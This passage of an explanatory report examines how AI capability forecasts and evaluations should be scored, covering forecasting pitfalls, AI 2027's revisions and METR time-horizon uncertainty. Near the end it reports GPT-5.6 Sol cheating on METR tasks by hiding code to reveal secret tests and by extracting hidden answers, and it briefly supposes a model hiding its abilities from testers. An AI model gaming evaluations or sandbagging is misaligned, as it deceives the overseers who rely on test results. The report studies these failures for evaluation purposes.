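| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scored by far the worst over all cases but the best on the extreme cases alone. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and were judged by the logarithmic score. A proper scoring rule stops being proper once someone drops cases according to how they turned out. For example, if people check forecasts of a yes-or-no event only when the event happens, no one can score better than a forecaster who always says 100 per cent.

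After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. But in 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them only in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the resulting incentive to warn. Someone who predicts a financial crisis every year attracts little notice while the economy does well, but gets television interviews and book sales when a crisis comes.

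A correct prediction of a rare event can even be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that people who weigh all the evidence seldom make extreme predictions, so those who make them, and are occasionally right, tend to rely on intuition. Data from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts were consistent with this pattern. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell gives the example of Sohn, a forecaster who had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before his success.

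Suppose a profession has 90 careful forecasters and ten doomsayers who always predict a crash. When a crash comes, 18 of the careful forecasters have predicted it, and so have all ten doomsayers. Doomsayers are then a tenth of the profession but more than a third of the 28 people who can claim to have seen the crash coming.

Tichy recommends grouping forecasts by the probability they gave, never by what happened. An evaluator collects every forecast of 10 per cent, including the forgotten ones, and checks whether about one in ten came true. Grouping by outcome makes even perfect forecasts look biased. Tichy, who works on forecasts for supermarkets, notes that when an item sells nothing on a given day, the shop's forecast always turns out too high, because nobody predicts negative sales. Similarly, after a disaster happens, everyone who gave it a probability below 100 per cent will seem to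 have underestimated it, including people whose estimates were exactly right.

Lerch and colleagues also test proper scores that give extra weight to extremes. These scores compare the stated chance of passing some high level with the result in every case, including those where nothing unusual happened. The extremist ranks last again under them. In their first simulation, however, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling a good forecaster from a bad one, so keeping the whole record matters more than choosing a special score for disasters.

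The dilemma weakens when events are highly predictable, because honest forecasters then assign high probabilities to the disasters that happen. New AI abilities may well be less predictable. If so, many people who had always predicted a serious AI disaster would gain a reputation for foresight after the first one, and readers could tell which of them had made real forecasts only by checking their full records.

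### What a run of non-events proves

The opposite mistake is to stop trusting someone because what they warned about hasn't happened yet. Suppose the shepherd boy warns of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers run out on two nights and find nothing, so they stay in bed on the third night, when the wolf comes.

Before the first shout, the villagers think it equally likely that the boy's 5 per cent is right and that no wolf will ever follow his shouts. A night when he shouts and no wolf comes is 95 per cent likely if he is right and certain if his shouts mean nothing, so each such night multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.95. After two, the villagers should put the chance that he is right at 47 per cent. After ten, the odds are 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60 to 1, which is a 37 per cent chance. It would take 43 such nights to bring the chance down to 10 per cent. Even if the boy is exactly right,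 there is a 60 per cent chance that no wolf follows any of his first ten shouts.

The villagers' decision should change even less than their opinion of the boy. The chance of a wolf was 2.5 per cent (half of 5 per cent) on the first night and 2.4 per cent on the third, and it would have been 1.9 per cent after ten quiet nights. So if running out was sensible on the first night, it almost certainly still was on the third.

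These sums agree with *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* about warners who give low probabilities. They also support its example of the doctor and the rising dose, because the danger a listener should prepare for can grow even as trust in the warner falls. Suppose a warner gives a 2 per cent chance of disaster at the first step, 4 per cent at the second, and so on up to 20 per cent at the tenth, and nothing happens. A listener who began with 50 per cent confidence in the warner should now have only 23 per cent, lower than for the boy after ten nights, because this warner claimed a greater danger. But the warner's figure for the eleventh step is 22 per cent, and 23 per cent of that is about 5 per cent, so the listener's own estimate of the danger is five times the 1 per cent it was at the first step.

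A listener who stops believing a warner altogether should go back to the base rate, which may not be zero. The essay's author admits he once got this wrong. He dismissed claims about an elderly president's mental decline because earlier ones had come to nothing, but by his own figures the risk for a man of that age was about 4 per cent a year, or 8 per cent over the two years since he had last looked.

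Ten warnings without a wolf don't vindicate the boy, though. At a 37 per cent probability that he is a good lookout, the villagers still can't tell whether he is good or useless, and the same argument could be used to defend him either way. A single correct warning would be much stronger evidence. Suppose wolves turn up on 1 per cent of nights whatever the boy does. After ten warnings without a wolf, the probability that he is a good lookout is 40 per cent, and a wolf after the eleventh raises it to 77 per cent. These calculations also treat each warning as independent, but ten warnings based on the same faulty test should count as something closer to one.

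### Why AI warnings are hard to score

Finley had 51 tornadoes to score against, but someone judging AI warnings may have three comparable events or none. If a forecaster warned of two out of three, the detection rate is 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 99 per cent.

Finley also forecast on a schedule, so he could count his correct negatives. AI developers usually publish only when something worries them, so no one can count theirs. Without that count, no one can calculate a false alarm rate or a Peirce score. The false alarm ratio, the detection rate and the critical success index can still be calculated, provided that somebody notices the events that had no warning. Developers could supply the count by publishing a probability for every new model.

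Vague wording also makes warnings hard to score. Finley's written test for success was a funnel-shaped cloud whose path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period. A warning that a model "may" give attackers significant help has no such test. Even with a clear test, someone has to notice the event and report it. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations and considered them too few. Criminals who use an AI system successfully have good reason not to report it.

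Many AI forecasts also have deadlines years away, and scoring them too soon gives a misleading result. A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2030 can come true at any time before then, but it can't fail until the year is over. Suppose a group makes 20 forecasts, each giving a 25 per cent chance that an ability will appear within four years. After one year, one ability may have appeared, and no forecast can have failed yet. The only settled forecast is one that came true, so the group seems to have been much too cautious. This is another case of the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring early selects only the forecasts whose events have happened. A fair evaluator waits until all 20 forecasts are due, or compares the number of events in the first year with the number the forecasters expected by then.

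A warning may also prevent the event it predicts, and the table then counts a successful warning as a false alarm. This problem affects forecasts of harm more than forecasts of capabilities, because testers can check whether a model can write an attack even if everyone has patched the software it targets.

### Forecasting abilities during training

Researchers can get around the shortage of events by creating them in experiments. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by a single author, trained many small models to predict when each would acquire an ability. Howe objects that nobody working on warning signs in training had scored them as forecasts, with lead times, false alarm rates and cases where the ability never appeared.

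The first half of the study uses 466 existing training runs of small networks, on arithmetic and on recognising handwritten digits, in which the network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after memorising its training examples. A forecaster that combined several signals predicted this jump a median of 10,400 training steps ahead, about 60 per cent of the delay. But when Howe changed the training method, the features that had kept its false alarms down stopped working, and its lead time collapsed. Another signal, which had shown a lead of 34,200 steps, gave false alarms on new runs.

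The second half is about how small language models develop induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Induction depends on a simpler component that forms first and looks back at the previous word or symbol. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point. Once the component's strength passed a set level, induction followed after a median of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training run. He used half the models to set a range of steps around this forecast, and induction appeared within that range in all 15 of the others. He then applied the rule, without changing it, to two new set-ups, and induction appeared within the predicted range in 10 of 10 models in one and 9 of 10 in the other.

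A rule based on the model's overall error ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the ability as it arrived. None of the scores in Finley's table reflects this difference, because a hit counts the same whether the warning came ten weeks or ten minutes ahead. Howe therefore reports lead time alongside every measure of skill.

To test for false alarms, he built runs in which induction could not develop, either because the training text contained no repetition or because the model had too few layers. The rule gave no false alarms in the 18 such runs behind his main result. However, a rule with a false alarm rate of 15.3 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of giving none in 18 runs (0.847¹⁸ ≈ 0.05), so at 95 per cent confidence the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 15 per cent. If one in 20 monitored abilities was going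 to develop, and the rule caught all of those, a 15 per cent false alarm rate would make about three in four warnings false. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take 299 runs without a false alarm.

The limit also applies only to cases like the ones tested. Howe then designed a training language in which the early component was useful in its own right, and the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, gave none. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, the rule suited to each case gave no false alarms, which lowers the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 9 per cent.

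Howe says he has not shown that the method works on the largest models. He studied one ability whose precursor researchers already knew, and most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A leading developer trains a given model once, so it can't learn the usual delay from 30 similar runs or check for false alarms using runs in which the ability was blocked. The delay also changes with the training method. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the delay 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, which forecasts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, and this forecast held in all five new runs. He can't explain why that proportion holds, so nobody knows whether it would hold in a model thousands of times larger.

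## How accurate have published AI capability forecasts been?

Published forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Panels of experts have badly underestimated how well AI systems would do on hard tests. AI 2027, probably the best-known forecast, predicted faster progress than most of its measures showed in 2025, but by late 2026 its authors thought actual progress had overtaken one important part of the forecast.

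### What the expert panels expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some participants were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute has since checked the forecasts for the 38 questions whose outcomes are known. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

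| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology can't explain their AI forecasts. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

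Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

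In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about AI, including what the best score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent by the time the institute published the survey.

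The test's organisers keep changing the problems, so scores on later sets may be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33 per cent or more regardless. A reader added that the set had only 15 problems. When the survey went out, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 per cent. The experts were clearly wrong about the top score, but they may have been less wrong about the models' underlying ability. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be partly luck.

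After outside criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the new panel, because the announcement had misdescribed a question in which people predicted a later judgement by the panel. A blogger called titotal published a full explanation of the error.

### What the authors of AI 2027 claimed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In the story, the first AI agents of 2025 are unreliable and struggle to find users. OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, then builds models that are especially good at AI research. AI systems take over programming early in 2027, and by the end of that year they are superintelligent, meaning far better than people at mental work.

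Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues announced the *AI 2027* scenario with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". The launch post on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The post cited Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 as a reason to take the scenario seriously. By the post's account, he had got nearly everything right, and two of the errors it lists were events he had predicted too late. He had expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022.

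In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vague predictions are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine. It is easy to underestimate how much detail lowers the chance that a whole story comes true. If a story has ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 per cent.

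The title also gave an earlier date than the authors' central estimates. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the date by which he thought it 50 per cent likely to exist, was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both figures. The year 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, which can fall well before the median when a forecaster allows for long delays.

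### The dispute over the timeline model

The forecasters supported their dates with a statistical model that critics attacked within months. One version extrapolated from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system is expected to complete at a given success rate. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady pace. The forecasters gave weight to the possibility that each doubling would be quicker than the last, which would make growth "superexponential".

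That assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon passes every finite length within 50 months, however short it was at the start. The same blogger, titotal, argued that there was little evidence for such a curve and that the curve largely determined the early dates. The authors kept the curve, but they agreed that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their model, and they dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

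People still disagree strongly about the time-horizon curve and so forecast very different dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of the method. They also admit that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of programming. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

### How the authors graded themselves

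*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, compared the project's own predictions for 2025 with events. It estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, with 100 per cent meaning on schedule. The overall figure was roughly 65 per cent.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
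| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score had risen 2.5 points from 72 per cent, but the authors had expected a 13-point rise. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The authors judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on pace, including weak demand for general-purpose agents.

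The authors got 65 per cent by averaging within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The authors rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of ability. This choice is reasonable, but the authors were scoring their own predictions when they made it.

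The forecast's apparent accuracy on METR's time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reached full coding automation in March 2027, so by that comparison the forecast was almost exactly right. The forecast looks much too fast when judged by the curve in the faulty graph, because progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted.

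"Uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, received the worst grade. An outside assessment published in the newsletter Second Thoughts drew attention to the low figure. One of the forecasters replied there that most of the shortfall came from lowering their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, not from slow growth during the year. They lowered it because a controlled trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

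In July 2026 the forecasters raised their overall figure to about 75 per cent, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August put it at 70 to 90 per cent. By then revenue was even further ahead of the scenario.

### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI forecasts later between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August, and then to December 2030. Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035.

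In spring 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Newly tested models had continued a fast trend, and both forecasters now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

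A much larger change followed in November. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's effect on AI research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

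The measure with the worst grade in February was ahead of schedule in November. The new figure is an estimate for one company, with a wide range, and outsiders can't fully check it. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Even so, he thought the acceleration had been obvious for months and was surprised that it surprised METR's staff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

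Others think AI 2027 is still far too fast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. Both his findings and METR's could be right, because METR's estimate concerns only Anthropic, while Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

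### How newspapers reported the revisions

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that the AI 2027 team had postponed its prediction. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Similar stories in Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had once been confident about 2027.

The AI Futures Project objected that most of the articles compared its old mode with a new median or something close to one. The Washington Post, for instance, compared the old mode of mid-2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030, a delay of about three and a half years. His median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028. Several papers also presented dates from the project's website as Kokotajlo's when they came from Lifland's settings, which gave later dates.

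The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. A forecaster who expects to revise a date can avoid much of this problem by publishing the median and the mode together from the start, using the same definition of the event. The forecasters' later updates make comparison even harder because they switch between predicting AGI, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher. The headline of their November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", left out the condition that nobody slows down.

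### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines into a community estimate. One long-running question is when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a set of tests including a form of the Turing test and playing an old video game. Another is about a "general" AI that meets harder tests.

| Date of the estimate | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
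|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not available |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved 16 months later in the 11 months to July 2026, so the expected wait grew by five months. In the spring and early summer, the median was still moving later, although the AI 2027 team had already begun moving its forecasts earlier. Metaculus' latest estimate is almost a year earlier than July's.

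Between October 2025 and June 2026, the crowd moved its forecast for general AI about four months earlier and its forecast for weakly general AI, the easier milestone, eight months later. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress overall, they would have moved both dates later, so some of the shift for weakly general AI probably came from that question's particular tests.

The Metaculus crowd has predicted AI progress too early before. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for a weakly general AI system, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had expected in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026. But even when a forecaster is well calibrated, the event should happen later than the median date about half the time.

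### Scoring the METR staff poll

In late 2025 someone at METR informally asked colleagues how long the best 50 per cent time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The longest then on record was 2 hours 42 minutes. The 12 people who answered gave an average probability of 68 per cent that the record would pass 16 hours, which would require it to double about every five months. Ten people gave an average of 29 per cent that it would pass 32 hours.

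METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This result doesn't establish whether the true horizon was above 16 hours. The staff's 68 per cent forecast has a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.10 if the horizon counts as above 16 hours and 0.46 if it doesn't. A 50 per cent forecast would have scored 0.25 either way. If the two scores are weighted by the chance that the horizon was above 16 hours, the staff's forecast beats a 50 per cent forecast only if that chance is above 59 per cent.

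On 20 November 2026, METR published longer time-horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a horizon of about 40 hours, the answer to both questions is yes.

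| How the two questions resolve | Score at 16 hours | Score at 32 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 16 hours but not above 32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Above both | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Above neither | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The new result settles the first question in the staff's favour, but their two forecasts together now score worse than chance. They correctly predicted that the horizon would grow quickly but underestimated its growth.

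Even this score is open to challenge, because the staff made their forecasts on the condition that METR would still be reporting something like its old measure, and METR has since added much longer tasks. The staff anticipated this problem and put the chance of an ambiguous outcome at around 40 per cent. Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited faults in the test. Forecasting questions about the longest horizon therefore need a rule for such runs before anyone makes a forecast.

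Forecasters outside METR expected even slower progress. In October 2025, traders on the play-money market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* gave only a 22 per cent chance that a model released by the end of August 2026 would have a time horizon of 16 hours or more. One METR researcher expected faster progress. Early in 2026, the researcher's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A few weeks later, in the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher raised it to more than 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured. A 40-hour work week falls between the two forecasts, closer to the first.

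### Whom to believe

The forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress were mostly about measurable skills, such as those tracked by mathematics and programming tests and METR's time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to a survey about 2025 also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what they did.

Many of the forecasts that overestimated the speed of AI progress were sweeping claims. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that failed. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau put a 60 per cent chance on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Forecasters have also overestimated progress on ordinary tests. In the survey about 2025, respondents expected the best system to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified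 by the end of the year, but it scored 81.

Which forecasters look most accurate depends on the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. Predicting higher scores would have helped on the questions from 2022, but it hurt in 2025, when forecasters as a group overestimated progress on benchmarks.

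The specialists' advantage over the superforecasters in 2022 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The specialists gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Treated as a single observation, they favour the specialists by only about three to one. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were equally accurate.

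The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The results therefore don't show that people who worry about human extinction have better judgement than people who dismiss the worry, or the reverse.

Most bold predictions about powerful AI have yet to be resolved, and some lack a stated probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but notes that only some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50 per cent. Sceptics of that date have also revised their forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its writer's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about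 15 per cent to just under 30.

The record so far gives better reasons to trust methods than people. Readers should prefer a group's median forecast to that of one member, and should ask why any forecast departs from the current trend. More of the 2022 questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists gave it 9 per cent. A yes would favour the specialists by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

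## How far can an early evaluation result be trusted?

AI 2027 changed its dates when METR published new test results, so any error in those results carried over into the forecasts. Test results understate a model's ability when testers fail to draw out everything it can do, and overstate it when tasks are faulty, answers have leaked into the training data or the model cheats. Early results are especially prone to both errors because testers have had little time to improve their set-up or look into suspicious successes.

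### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can find its way around unfamiliar environments. A harness is the software around a model that gives it information and tools and keeps track of its work. On the same day, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

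The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing companies. The 99.9 per cent figure is more useful for judging what skilled users could get the model to do, because they can build a better harness too. If a company had set a capability threshold of 80 per cent on this test, Astra would have been below it with one harness and above it with the other. The foundation's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, and a ranking like that can be reliable even when the score is uncertain.

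*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, how testers drew out a model's ability mattered much more than which version they tested.

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a harness that suits it and fixing failures unrelated to ability. It then runs each task in the main set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and several people review the runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks, so an evaluator with only three days must leave something out. Skipping the practice stage will tend to understate the model's ability, and skipping the review will tend to overstate it.

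### The chance of noticing a crossed threshold

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula for how likely testers are to notice that a model has passed a capability threshold. The paper places all dangerous abilities on a single scale and measures the distance, d, by which the model is past the threshold. The sensitivity of the tests, k, is how readily they detect danger per unit of the scale.

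If we cut the stretch of length d past the threshold into thin slices of width w, the tests have about a k × w chance of catching the danger in any one slice. As the slices get thinner, the chance of missing it in every slice approaches exp(−k × d), so the chance of catching it is 1 − exp(−k × d).

| Distance past the threshold | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 39% | 86% |
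| 3 units | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 5 units | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The units and sensitivities are illustrative. If k is constant, the most dangerous ability found in testing will on average be about 1/k units below the model's true level, or two units when k is 0.5.

Testers may also have good tests only for dangers near the threshold. If k is 0.5 for the first unit past it and 0.1 after that, a model five units past the threshold has a 41 per cent chance of having gone undetected, compared with 8 per cent if k had stayed at 0.5. Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause this pattern, because companies in a hurry to release will cut spending on new tests, and this will weaken the tests for the most severe dangers the most.

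A clean result is only weak evidence that a model is below the threshold if the model may have only just crossed it. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be safely below the threshold or one unit past it. If k is 0.5 and the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is past the threshold falls only from 50 to 38 per cent. If the developer's concern were instead that the model was three units past, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

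Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fit on one scale, and nobody has good estimates of k. They also assume that tests never show a danger that isn't there, so the formula covers false reassurance but not false alarms. The formula also treats a miss in one slice as independent of a miss in the next. If the testers never gave the model the right tool, or if the model hid its ability, they would probably miss the danger in every slice, and the true chance of noticing it would be lower than in the table.

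### How precise are METR's time horizons?

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on about 230 tasks. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the strongest models, h depends on a few long tasks whose length is uncertain. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

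METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He thought many readers overstated the precision of these measurements.

In March 2026 METR (2026) explained an error in the calculation. The software had penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were too flat, which lengthened the 50 per cent horizons of strong models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and several of the remaining uncertainties are larger than that.

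| Source of doubt | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Which type of curve METR fits | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |

The choice of curve can cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its results improve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and there were no tasks over 30 hours to constrain its other end.

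Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at the type of problem that caused most of the difference. Outsiders couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the model had seen the answers or was good at those problems.

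Most of the alternatives METR tried gave lower figures, but they generally stayed within the published intervals. Readers who had noted the intervals therefore had little reason to be surprised by the correction, unlike those who had remembered only a single number.

The long-run trend is more reliable than any one model's figure. If horizons have grown a thousandfold, they have doubled about ten times, and a twofold error at one end would change that count by only one. The same METR author still defends the estimated doubling time for this reason. A recent acceleration is harder to establish because the evidence for it comes from the newest models and the longest tasks, where the data are least certain.

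### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong because the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its usual harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

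| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Each way of handling runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence from several of the long tasks, and the resulting interval has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

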